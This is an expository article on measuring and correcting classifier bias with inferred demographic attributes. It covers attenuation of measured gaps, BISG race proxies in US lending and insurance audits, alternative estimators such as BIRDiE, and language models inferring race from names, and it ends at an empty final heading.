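# Inferred and true demographic attributes in fairness audits and corrections of classifiers

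## What it means to audit or correct a classifier with inferred attributes

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, for example loans to approve or refuse, job applicants to invite or pass over, and comments to leave or remove. A fairness audit measures whether its results differ between demographic groups, such as women and men. A fairness correction reduces such differences by changing the data, the training or the decisions. Auditors and developers need to know who belongs to which group, but often do not, so they predict membership from information they do have, such as a surname, an address, a piece of writing or a photograph.

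The true attribute is the group label used as the reference, usually the one people report for themselves. The inferred attribute is a group label, or a probability for each group, predicted from other data about the person. The attribute predictor is the model or formula that makes this prediction. It is separate from the classifier under audit, but its errors can make that classifier look more or less fair than it is.

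### Why the group label is missing

Lending in the United States is the clearest case of a legal bar on asking for demographic attributes. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. But lenders must collect some of this information for home loans, and any lender may ask for it in a compliance self-test if applicants are free not to answer. So mortgage files usually contain race, while card and car loan files usually do not. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) note in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that card and car lenders must show that they do not discriminate by race, even though they may not require applicants to state it.

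European data protection law gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include race but not gender or age. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, loosened the restrictions somewhat in July 2026. Previously, only providers of high-risk AI systems had a specific legal basis for processing special-category data to find and correct bias. The amendment extends that basis to organisations that use such systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also not share the special-category data with other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

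Company practice is often more cautious than the law. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, most of them technology companies. Nearly all companies that collected their own data had gender and age. Few practitioners had access to data on race outside employment, healthcare and some financial services, so most did not test for racial bias at all. Their organisations also discouraged inferring race, possibly because people can request the data a company holds about them, and lawyers were unsure whether the company would have to disclose an inferred race.

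Demographic data can also be missing because a platform stopped asking for it. In September 2021 the job site Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their age and gender, so that recruiters could not take either into account. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) therefore had to infer gender from first names to measure gender bias on the site. People also leave fields blank. According to a figure cited in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), 14% of Meta's teenage users share a complete profile. Some platforms use both self-reported and inferred attributes. At LinkedIn, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) combines a small survey of self-reported race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a formula that computes race probabilities from surname and place of residence.

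### Three definitions of a fair result

A is the true attribute, with two groups a and b, and Â is the inferred attribute. Y is the outcome the classifier is meant to predict, with Y = 1 for the favourable outcome, such as repaying a loan. Ŷ is the classifier's decision, with Ŷ = 1 for a positive decision, such as granting the loan.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions:

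P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The demographic parity gap is the left side minus the right. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people with the favourable outcome, so it requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)

The equal opportunity gap is again the difference. Equalized odds adds the same condition for people with Y = 0, which makes the false positive rates equal as well:

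P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they saw two flaws in demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy demographic parity by picking sound borrowers in one group and unsound ones in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Suppose 60% of group a and 40% of group b would repay, and a classifier grants loans to exactly those people. Its demographic parity gap is 0.20 and its equal opportunity gap is zero. To use the newer definitions, however, an auditor has to know Y, and a lender learns whether an applicant repays only by making the loan.

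All three definitions condition on A. An auditor who doesn't have A uses Â instead, and the formulas then describe groups formed from the attribute predictor's outputs.

### Four places where the attribute enters

In *measuring*, an auditor uses the group labels only to compare results between groups, not to make decisions. Chen and colleagues note that US regulators have used imputed race this way. Lenders may not use the same imputed labels in lending decisions.

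In *training*, a developer uses the group labels of past cases to correct the classifier, for example by adding to the training objective a limit on the gap between groups. The finished classifier then runs without group labels. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, assume this arrangement because the law commonly bars using the attribute in the decision itself.

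*Deciding at test time* means that the system looks up the group of each new person, for instance to apply a different score threshold to each group. The correction that Hardt and colleagues propose does this through post-processing, which changes the trained model's decisions without changing the model. A developer needs data on scores, groups and outcomes together to construct the correction, and the system needs each new person's score and group to run it. US lenders cannot run it on race or sex. *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), part of the manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank supervisor, restates the rule that, except where the law permits otherwise, a creditor shall not consider these characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) raises a further objection to using inferred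 attributes, which is that the system attaches a sensitive label to someone who never provided it, and for some people the label is wrong. The paper recommends predicted groups only where an operator already holds the attribute lawfully, or where the inference stays inside the operator's own audit.

*Checking* is the measurement of the gap after the correction.

The quality of the labels can differ between building a correction, applying it and checking it. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) analyses a correction built on corrupted labels and then applied to people whose true attribute the decision maker can see, as is usual in hiring. A correction both trained and checked on inferred labels is more troublesome, and it is also likely, since an organisation that lacks true labels for training will usually lack them for the check. The check then measures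 what the correction was trained to achieve, so a good result is to be expected whatever happened to the true groups. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) starts from the question of what can be said about the true groups when a classifier satisfies a fairness constraint for the noisy ones. Researchers can answer this by experiment only if they also have the true labels and use them for the check.

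### An example with 10,000 people

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often an attribute predictor assigns members of each group to the right group and to the wrong one. In an example with 10,000 people, 5,000 in each group, the classifier gives a positive decision to 60% of group a and 40% of group b, so the true demographic parity gap is 0.20. The attribute predictor is right for 80% of each group. Its errors are outcome-independent, meaning that within a true group they are unrelated to the classifier's decision or the person's outcome. Misclassified people therefore receive positive decisions at the rate of their true group.

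| | Inferred a | Inferred b | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True a | 4,000 people, 2,400 positive | 1,000 people, 600 positive | 5,000 people, 3,000 positive |
| True b | 1,000 people, 400 positive | 4,000 people, 1,600 positive | 5,000 people, 2,000 positive |
| All | 5,000 people, 2,800 positive | 5,000 people, 2,200 positive | 10,000 people, 5,000 positive |

An auditor who sees only the inferred groups uses the bottom row, where the rates are 2,800 / 5,000 = 0.56 and 2,200 / 5,000 = 0.44, a gap of 0.12. This is two fifths smaller than the gap between the true groups, although the decisions are the same. The gap shrinks because a fifth of the people in each inferred group belong to the other true group, which brings the two rates closer together.

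The general rule follows in two lines. Let p(a) and p(b) be the true rates of positive decisions. Let α be the share of people in inferred group a who really belong to b, and β the share of people in inferred group b who really belong to a. Each measured rate is a mixture:

m(a) = (1 − α) · p(a) + α · p(b)

m(b) = β · p(a) + (1 − β) · p(b)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

m(a) − m(b) = (1 − α − β) · [p(a) − p(b)]

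The measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two shares of wrongly placed people. In the example, that is 0.20 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 0.12. Lamy and colleagues prove the rule for demographic parity and equal opportunity. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, derive the same shrinkage for race labels assigned from names within one geographic area.

Under this rule, an audit can miss or understate a gap but, sampling error aside, cannot show one that doesn't exist. In the extreme case, a company assigns its customers to groups by tossing a coin. If the two groups are of equal size, α and β are both 0.5, the factor is zero, and every classifier the company audits looks perfectly fair. These results depend on the errors being outcome-independent. When the errors are correlated with the decisions, the measured gap can exceed the true one. In a toy lending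 example by Chen and colleagues, a true gap of 40 percentage points is measured as 100.

α and β are shares of the *inferred* groups (the columns of the matrix), but people usually quote a predictor's accuracy by *true* group (the rows), so it is easy to put the wrong numbers into the formula. The error rates match in the example only because the groups are equally large and the predictor is equally accurate for both. An audit of this kind underestimates the gap most when one group is a small minority. If group a has 9,000 members and group b has 1,000, with the same 80% accuracy and outcome-independent errors, the predictor places 1,800 members of a in inferred group b, alongside only 800 members of b, so β is 0.69. Inferred group a has 7,400 members, of whom 200 belong to b, so α is 0.03. The factor falls to 0.28, and the audit measures the true gap of 0.20 as less than 0.06.

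For equal opportunity the rule has the same form, but the shares must be computed only among people with Y = 1, and these can differ from α and β. If 3,000 members of a and 1,000 members of b in the earlier groups of 5,000 would repay, the inferred group a contains 2,400 repayers from a and 200 from b, and the inferred group b contains 800 repayers from b and 600 from a. The factor is then about 0.49 instead of 0.60. With the same predictor and the same accuracy, an equal opportunity gap of 0.20 would be measured as about 0.10. Auditing equalized odds also requires the shares among people with Y = 0.

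### Undoing the shrinkage

An auditor who knows α and β can reverse the calculation to recover the true gap: 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.20. To learn α and β, the auditor can collect true labels for a sample of people or estimate them from the noisy data alone, as Lamy and colleagues do, which requires further assumptions. Dividing by 0.6 also enlarges the sampling error, so the auditor needs nearly three times as many people to estimate the true gap as precisely as with true labels.

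Some comparisons between classifiers can be made without correcting the measured gap. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) relies on the measured gap being proportional to the true one. If a developer tests two versions of a classifier on the same people with the same inferred labels, and the errors in those labels are unrelated to either version's decisions, the version with the smaller measured gap also has the smaller true gap.

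A correction trained to meet a fixed target on inferred labels can miss that target on the true ones. Suppose a developer trains a correction to reduce the demographic parity gap to 0.05 and measures exactly 0.05 afterwards, using the inferred labels from the example. The true gap is 0.05 / 0.6, or about 0.083, but repeating the measurement with the same labels would give 0.05 again. Lamy and colleagues propose tightening the target by the same factor, which here means training for a measured gap of 0.03. This works as long as the errors remain outcome-independent after the correction, a condition that fails when the corrected decisions themselves depend on the inferred label.

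### Hard labels and probabilities

The predictor in the example gives everyone a hard label, which places them in a single group. Many predictors first compute a probability for each group, and Chen and colleagues compare two ways to use these probabilities in an audit. Their thresholded estimator assigns a person to a group if the probability exceeds a cut-off of one half or more, and leaves everyone else unlabeled. The confusion matrix then has a third column for unlabeled people, and the gap is measured only among those with a label. (The name-based predictor in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* also has this column, because it gives no label when a first name is blank or absent from its training data.) Their weighted estimator includes everyone, so a person with a probability of 0.7 for group a and 0.3 for group b counts as 0.7 of a member of a and 0.3 of a member of b.

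Averaging people's race probabilities gives better estimates of group sizes than assigning each person to the most likely race. Chasalow and colleagues tested both methods on the Florida voter file, in which voters report their own race. Assigning each voter to the most likely race according to BISG overestimated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2 points. Averaging the probabilities underestimated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8 points.

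Weighting by predicted probabilities does not necessarily recover the true gap. Suppose the predictor in the 10,000-person example gives a probability of 0.8 to the group it rates more likely, and is right exactly 80% of the time. The weighted rate for group a is 0.8 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.536, the rate for group b is 0.464, and the gap is 0.072, which is further from the true gap than the 0.12 from hard labels. Chen and colleagues show that the weighted estimator is correct if, among people with the same name, address or other predictive data, decisions do not depend on the true group. That condition fails in this example, because among the people with a 0.8 probability for group a, true members of a get a positive decision 60% of the time and the others 40%. Chasalow and colleagues still prefer probabilities, because later statistical steps can use them under a different assumption, that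 decisions do not depend on a person's name once race and place of residence are known.

### What "true" refers to

Self-reported labels, like those in the Florida voter file, are the usual reference, but even they contain errors. Lamy and colleagues mention survey respondents who hide their group for fear of discrimination. Many image datasets have no self-reported labels. In CelebA, a widely used set of celebrity photographs, third parties filled in the "Male" field from the photographs, and *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* warns against reading it as the gender with which a person identifies. A predictor's accuracy on this field measures how often it agrees with the annotators. If the predictor and the annotators misjudge the same faces, the confusion matrix counts those cases as correct.

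Sometimes an audit should measure perceived attributes, because a decision maker who discriminates acts on what they believe a person to be. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that infer a customer's attributes, and requires an audit against the inferred attribute as well as the true one. In its worked example, the auditor recovers the agent's guess from its reasoning trace. At equal risk, the rate of adverse actions was on average 6.0 percentage points higher for accounts that the agent inferred to be women's than for those it inferred to be men's. An audit for discrimination by perceived gender uses the agent's guess as the reference label, so it counts a customer wrongly inferred to be a woman as a woman.

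## Lending audits with race inferred from surname and address

US lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, so a supervisor checking whether Black car buyers pay more interest than white ones usually has only names, addresses and loan terms. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises consumer lending, used BISG to estimate borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. Mortgage records include reported race, so researchers can use them to check audits that rely on such estimates.

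### Race probabilities from a surname and an address

BISG starts from a Census Bureau list of 151,671 surnames, which gives the share of each name's holders who belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. It then adjusts these shares for the place where the person lives, using Bayes' rule. For a person with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′)

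P(r | s) is the share of people named s who belong to group r. P(g | r) is the share of group r's US population that lives in area g. The sum runs over all six groups and makes the probabilities add up to one.

The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) includes a worked example for a person named Smith who lives in California.

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | BISG probability |
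|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.00% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.61% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.37% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.54% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.65% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.83% |

The products add up to 8.06%, so the probability that a Smith in California is Black is 1.34 / 8.06, or about 16.6%. This is lower than the 22.22% for Smiths nationally because California has a smaller share of the country's Black adults than of its white adults. Knowing only a person's state reveals little about their race, so the CFPB used the census block group, an area of a few streets, where it could. Suppose a block group contains ten times as large a share of the country's Black adults as of its white adults. Ignoring the four smaller groups, the probability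 that a Smith who lives there is Black is 222.2 / (222.2 + 73.35), or about 0.75.

Multiplying the two shares is correct only if surname and place of residence are independent within each racial group. The CFPB's example of a violation is a neighbourhood that attracts Black people named Jones more than it attracts other Black people or other Joneses. The assumption also fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other, and when racial categories are broad. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States.

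The CFPB tested the formula on 216,798 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. It had to drop 12%, nearly all because the surname was not on the census list. Among the remaining 190,435, the correlation between the BISG probability of being Black and reported race was 0.70, compared with 0.40 using surnames alone and 0.58 using addresses alone. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the address added little to the surname. BISG was nearly useless for identifying American Indians and Alaska Natives. Of the 248 applicants who reported this background, it gave 238 a probability below 10%.

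The probabilities also overstated the number of minority applicants. They put the share of Black applicants at 7.5%, while 6.2% of applicants reported being Black. The CFPB suggested this was probably because the census describes all adults, whereas mortgage applicants are disproportionately white.

### The Ally case

In December 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice acted against Ally, a large car lender, over discriminatory loan pricing. Ally paid $98 million to settle the charges, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom, including $80 million for borrowers. It denied discriminating and said its own analysis showed no measurable discrimination by car dealers. Cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota Motor Credit followed in 2015 and 2016. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes the controversy over whether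 inferred race could support such penalties. A 2015 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee called the method "junk science" in its title.

Craig (2016) argued in *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* that the CFPB could not know which borrowers belonged to a minority, and so would probably contact many who did not. This is a stronger objection to the payments than to the measurement, because the CFPB can use probabilities to estimate an average gap without knowing any borrower's race, but it has to choose which individuals to pay.

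Another objection was that BISG exaggerated racial disparities. Baines and Courchane studied the method in 2014 for the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, using mortgage data with reported race. According to F&I and Showroom, BISG inflated the disparities in interest paid by African Americans by 87%. The magazine also writes that BISG identified African Americans correctly less than 25% of the time with an 80% probability. This probably means that BISG identifies fewer than a quarter of African Americans at an 80% cut-off, not that most of its labels are wrong. In the CFPB's own sample, BISG identified only 39% of Black applicants at the same cut-off, but 89% of the people it labeled Black had reported being Black.

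The CFPB used the probabilities directly instead of applying a cut-off, and warned that cut-offs undercount minorities. In its sample, 11,073 applicants had reported being Hispanic, but an 80% cut-off classified only 8,314 as Hispanic. The agency expected cut-offs to shrink measured gaps as well, if anything. But the industry study had found larger gaps, and Chen and colleagues set out to explain why in *Fairness Under Unawareness*.

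### Why cut-offs can overstate a gap

The paper compares the thresholded estimator, which gives people hard labels, with the weighted estimator, which counts each person partly in each group. Let Z be the data used to infer race, such as surname and address. As before, A is the true group and Ŷ the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for an approval. In a large sample, the error in the weighted approval rate of group u is

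weighted rate(u) − true rate(u) = − E[Cov(1{A = u}, Ŷ | Z)] / P(A = u)

The term 1{A = u} equals one for members of group u and zero for everyone else. The covariance is positive if, among people with the same surname and address data Z, members of u are approved more often than others. If white applicants are approved more often than Black applicants with the same Z, weighting makes the white approval rate too low and the Black rate too high, so it understates the gap.

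The error of the thresholded estimator has more parts:

thresholded rate(u) − true rate(u) = Δ₁ · C₁ − Δ₂ · C₂ + (Δ₁ − Δ₂) · C₃

Δ₁ is the approval rate of non-members of u minus that of members, among people whom the auditor labels u. Δ₂ is the approval rate of people without the label u minus that of people with it, among true members of u. The three weights depend on how accurate the labels are. If h is the share of u's members who receive the label u, and v is the share of people labelled u who belong to it, then C₁ = h(1 − v), C₂ = v(1 − h) and C₃ = (1 − h)(1 − v).

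When race is inferred from place, Δ₁ mostly captures differences between races within the same kind of neighbourhood, and Δ₂ captures differences between neighbourhoods within the same race. The two can shift the measured gap in opposite directions.

In an extension of the paper's toy example, Northside has 70 residents from group a and 30 from group b, and Southside has the reverse. An auditor who knows only addresses gives each Northside resident a 0.7 probability of being in group a, and each Southside resident a 0.3 probability. With a cut-off of 0.5, the auditor labels everyone in Northside a and everyone in Southside b.

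The auditor can also use a regression, which fits a straight line to approval rates as the probability of belonging to a group rises. The estimated gap is the difference between the line's values at probability zero and probability one. The CFPB did not publish how it turned probabilities into gaps. Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, assumed that the CFPB used such a regression, as Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) note in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*.

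The table gives each method's result in percentage points. The true gap is 20 points in every row.

| What affects approval | True gap | Hard labels | Weighting | Regression on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group only (a is 20 points ahead of b in each neighbourhood) | 20 | 8 | 3.2 | 20 |
| Neighbourhood only (Northside is 50 points ahead for both groups) | 20 | 50 | 20 | 125 |
| Both (10 points for group, 25 for neighbourhood) | 20 | 29 | 11.6 | 72.5 |

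In the first row, the labelling errors do not depend on the decision, so the attenuation rule holds and the measured gap is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the true gap. In the second row, members of b who live in Northside are labelled a and are approved more often than other members of b. The labelling errors therefore depend on the decision, and the rule no longer applies. In this example, hard labels overstate the gap when neighbourhood has a larger effect than group, and understate it when neighbourhood has a smaller effect.

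Regression assumes that address makes no difference among people of the same group, and it is right in the first row because this is true there. Weighting is right in the second row, where group makes no difference among people with the same address. Each method is badly wrong when the other's assumption holds. An auditor would notice an impossible gap of 125 points, but not a smaller error of the same kind.

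Chen and colleagues then examined about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public records omit surnames, so the researchers inferred race from census tract alone. Hard labels overstated the white-Black and white-Hispanic gaps in approval rates, while weighting understated both. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants unlabelled, up from 6.5%. With a high cut-off, only applicants in overwhelmingly Black tracts were labelled Black, and Black applicants in those tracts were approved less often than those elsewhere.

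For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who are less segregated from white applicants, hard labels could overestimate or underestimate the gap, and weighting underestimated it only slightly. The experiment gave neighbourhood differences as much influence as possible because it inferred race from the census tract alone. The paper attributes the inflated gaps in earlier BISG studies to the same mechanism, since BISG also uses addresses, but it did not test BISG.

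In these mortgage data, the true white–Black gap lay between the two estimates. An auditor cannot rely on this pattern, because both estimates are too small in the first row of the table.

### Surname as an instrument for race

McCartan and colleagues argue that the assumption behind weighting is rarely credible, because race affects people's lives in many ways that surname and address do not capture. Their method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), instead assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Under this assumption, white voters named Smith are as likely to register as Democrats as white voters named Thomas in the same area. Surname can then serve as an instrument for race, a variable that carries information about race but has no separate link to the outcome.

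Suppose a town has two surnames. Of the people with one surname, 80% are Black and 20% white, and 70% are registered Democrats. Of the people with the other, 20% are Black and 80% white, and 40% are registered Democrats. If x is the Democratic share among Black residents and y the share among white residents, then

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.70

0.2x + 0.8y = 0.40

The solution is x = 0.80 and y = 0.30, a gap of 50 points. Hard labels would give 30 points, and weighting would give 18 if the surnames were equally common. Real data have thousands of surnames and only a few racial groups, so there are far more equations than unknowns. BIRDiE fits the equations with a statistical model that keeps every rate between zero and one. One version also uses data from other areas when estimating rates for areas with few residents. The method can compare surnames within each area, so differences between areas need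 not distort the result as they do in a plain regression on the probabilities.

The test used a random sample of one million voters from North Carolina, where people report their race when they register. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to be registered Democrats. Estimates of this gap from the same BISG probabilities were 24.1 points with weighting, 32.5 with hard labels, and 47.9 and 48.5 with the two versions of BIRDiE. Hard labels understated the gap here, as expected for an outcome that differs strongly by race even among neighbours.

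More precise addresses helped much less than a better estimator. BISG classified 76.2% of voters correctly when it used counties and 79.6% when it used census blocks, but the estimated gaps improved only slightly. The estimate requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of being Black are Black.

BIRDiE's assumption fails if the decision maker discriminates by name. For example, if a loan officer turns away applicants with Hispanic-sounding surnames, surname directly affects the outcome. It also fails if a racial category includes people whose surnames and outcomes both differ by country of origin. The software lets an analyst add a rough classification of surnames by origin and see whether the result changes.

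Weighting can be the better choice when an algorithm makes the decision. McCartan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both note that weighting is correct if the prediction of race uses every input the algorithm uses, because people with identical inputs then get identical decisions, whatever their race. For a lending model, however, the auditor would need to know how race varies with income, credit history and every other input, as well as with surname and address. Census tables of names and places do not supply this.

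### Regression for credit approval

Fisher and colleagues, affiliated with the company Stratyfy, adapted the instrument approach to credit approval using ordinary regression on the probabilities, as in the last column of the table above. They proved that the regression finds the true approval rates if the probabilities are calibrated and if, among applicants of the same race, approval is unrelated to the data used to infer race. With BISG, that data includes address as well as surname, so the second condition is stronger than BIRDiE's.

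The researchers tested the method on 54,248 applications for home purchase loans in the Los Angeles area in 2023. The records contain reported race and census tract but no surnames, so the researchers drew an artificial surname for each applicant from the surname distribution for that person's race, and repeated this 10,000 times. Black applicants were approved at 86.9% of the white rate. Estimates of this ratio had a root mean squared error of 10.6 percentage points when weighted with standard BISG and 2.2 points with the best regression.

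Part of this improvement came from better probabilities. Hispanic people are 45.1% of the area's population but only 17.4% of the applicants, so a formula that starts from the population greatly overestimates their share of applicants. Fisher and colleagues adjusted the starting shares to the applicants' incomes, which lowered the estimated Hispanic share to 26.0%. The artificial surnames also favour the method, because they are unrelated to approval within each race by construction. The addresses were real, though, and the regression still did well.

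All the conventional methods in this test, including hard labels, underestimated the gap between Black and white approval rates, whereas Chen and colleagues found that hard labels overestimated it in national data. So an auditor cannot assume that the error will have the same direction in one loan portfolio as in another.

Regression can also be less accurate than hard labels or weighting, the methods it is meant to replace. In a simulation with five areas, an effect of about 30 percentage points on approval in one area was enough to cause this. Fisher and colleagues suggest inferring race from surname alone when location affects approval directly. This removes the problem, but the estimates vary more because surnames separate the groups less well.

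Evidence from loans other than mortgages is scarcer. Fisher and colleagues cite work by Greenwald and co-authors on small business loan applications made through the online marketplace Lendio between 2017 and 2019. Weighting with BISG gave a gap in approval rates of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when race was inferred from images. Both methods infer race, so the comparison does not establish the true gap.

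### Who is misclassified, and what this does to a price audit

Price audits usually use regression to compare people who are alike in permitted factors, such as age. Xin and colleagues studied the effect of using a hard label for race in such a regression. They linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their race, to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age group and gender. They inferred race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, and assigned each voter to the most likely group.

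The predictor labelled 91% of white voters correctly, but only 65% of Black voters and 57% of Asian voters. It labelled 32% of Black voters as white, and 7% of white voters as Black. Accuracy figures can obscure these differences. The 73.9% that Xin and colleagues report for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who are Black, not the share of Black voters labelled correctly.

Location also affects who is misclassified. For every 100 Black voters in a ZIP code beyond the number implied by the statewide share, the predicted count of Black voters minus the true count rose by about 22. The predictor tends to assign people to the group that dominates their area, so Black residents of white areas are especially likely to be labelled white. Xin and colleagues cite Argyle and Barber (2024), who found that BISG's errors vary with a neighbourhood's racial composition and socioeconomic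 conditions. Argyle and Barber try to correct for this by training a second model on BISG's output and neighbourhood data.

Xin and colleagues separated two effects of these errors on the measured price gap. They first replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's true group and compared the inferred groups. This isolates the effect of mixing groups, because the errors are then unrelated to premiums within a true group. They then repeated the comparison with the actual premiums. The table gives the difference from white voters, in dollars a month.

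| Group | Reported race | Inferred race, mixing only | Inferred race, actual premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

When mislabelling only mixes the groups, every gap shrinks, as the attenuation rule predicts. With the actual premiums, however, the gap for Black voters measured with inferred race is 29% larger than the true gap. People labelled Black tend to live in areas where Black residents are concentrated, and premiums there differ from those elsewhere.

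Adding control variables did not remove the error from inferring race. With age and gender in the regression, the gap for Black voters was $2.55 using reported race and $3.26 using inferred race. Adding the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced these gaps to $1.74 and $2.27. For the other groups, the two estimates differed by about 5% or less once controls were included. An auditor using inferred race would therefore have measured most gaps almost correctly but overstated the Black–white gap by about 30%, and could not have told from the data which estimates were accurate.

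The study is an extreme case because everyone of the same age group and gender in a ZIP code pays the same premium. Race can affect the price only through place, age and gender, as in the "neighbourhood only" row of the earlier example. Real insurers and lenders also use individual information, such as driving records or credit scores, so the overstatement could be smaller or become an understatement. Xin and colleagues recommend using an audit with inferred race as a diagnostic tool, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. As an alternative, they point to trusted third parties that hold demographic data and run the comparison without showing the company anyone's race.

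### Disparate-impact enforcement in 2026

US regulators have used inferred race to assess disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that does not mention race still puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. By late 2026, federal agencies had withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement. A change to the federal lending rule is in litigation, and California has passed its own bill.

State insurance regulation is a newer use for these methods. Xin and colleagues describe a draft testing framework in Colorado and a circular letter from New York's insurance regulator, both of which raise the possibility of inferring race when insurers have no direct data on it. Insurers without race data would face the same choice between estimators as lenders, and their premiums often depend directly on where a customer lives.

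## Race inferred from full names by language models

BISG uses a person's surname and address but not their first name. For surnames too rare for the census list, it relies only on the racial make-up of the area. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text in which full names often appear beside an ethnic or national background. They can therefore classify many names without special training, and the best of them label more people correctly than BISG does. Researchers can use them to test directly whether a more accurate attribute predictor gives a more accurate audit.

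### Accuracy on voter files

Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, tested six models in January 2026 on voters in Florida and North Carolina, who report their race when they register. Each state's sample had 10,000 voters, 2,500 from each of four racial groups. The prompt contained the voter's full name and county and asked the model to reply with only one racial category. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, classified 83.8% of voters correctly in Florida and 83.5% in North Carolina. BISG, using surname and county, reached 68.2% and 68.9%.

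Much of the difference came from first names. Without them, Gemini's accuracy in Florida fell to 76.0%, whereas removing the county lowered it only to 82.8%. The comparison therefore put BISG at a disadvantage, because it did not use first names. In October, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) corrected this by adding a version of BISG that uses first and middle names. It reuses the January paper's samples and Gemini results and extends the test to 35 models. The new version of BISG reached 78.0% accuracy in Florida and 78.4% in North Carolina, which reduces Gemini's lead from about 15 percentage points to between 5 and 6.

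The table gives the share of each group in Florida that each method labelled correctly. The last row is calculated for a hypothetical electorate that is 60% white, 15% Black, 20% Hispanic and 5% Asian.

| Group | BISG | BISG with first and middle names | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8% | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| Black | 48.8% | 67.0% | 81.7% |
| Hispanic | 88.8% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Asian | 48.5% | 60.4% | 72.8% |
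| All, groups of equal size | 68.2% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| All, invented electorate | 79.6% | 86.6% | 87.4% |

BISG looks worse in a balanced sample than it would in ordinary use. Where most residents are white, it tends to label people with ambiguous surnames white. This is right for most residents but wrong for many Black and Asian voters, who make up half of the balanced sample. About 60% of voters in both states are white, and with a similar mix (last row), Gemini's lead over BISG with full names almost disappears. The difference for Black voters remains, which affects audits of Black–white gaps.

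Dasanaike compared all 35 models, each at its lowest reasoning setting, on 2,000 voters from each of four states. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat BISG with full names in every state. More reasoning sometimes made the labels much worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini classified 73% of voters correctly with reasoning switched off. With high reasoning, it labelled 91% of the balanced sample white and was right for only 33%.

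Memorisation does not seem to explain the results. North Carolina posts its voter file online, so a model could have memorised some voters' races, but accuracy held for voters who registered after the models' training ended and for invented names. The models also outperformed BISG in Alabama and South Carolina, which do not post their voter files.

### From better labels to better gaps

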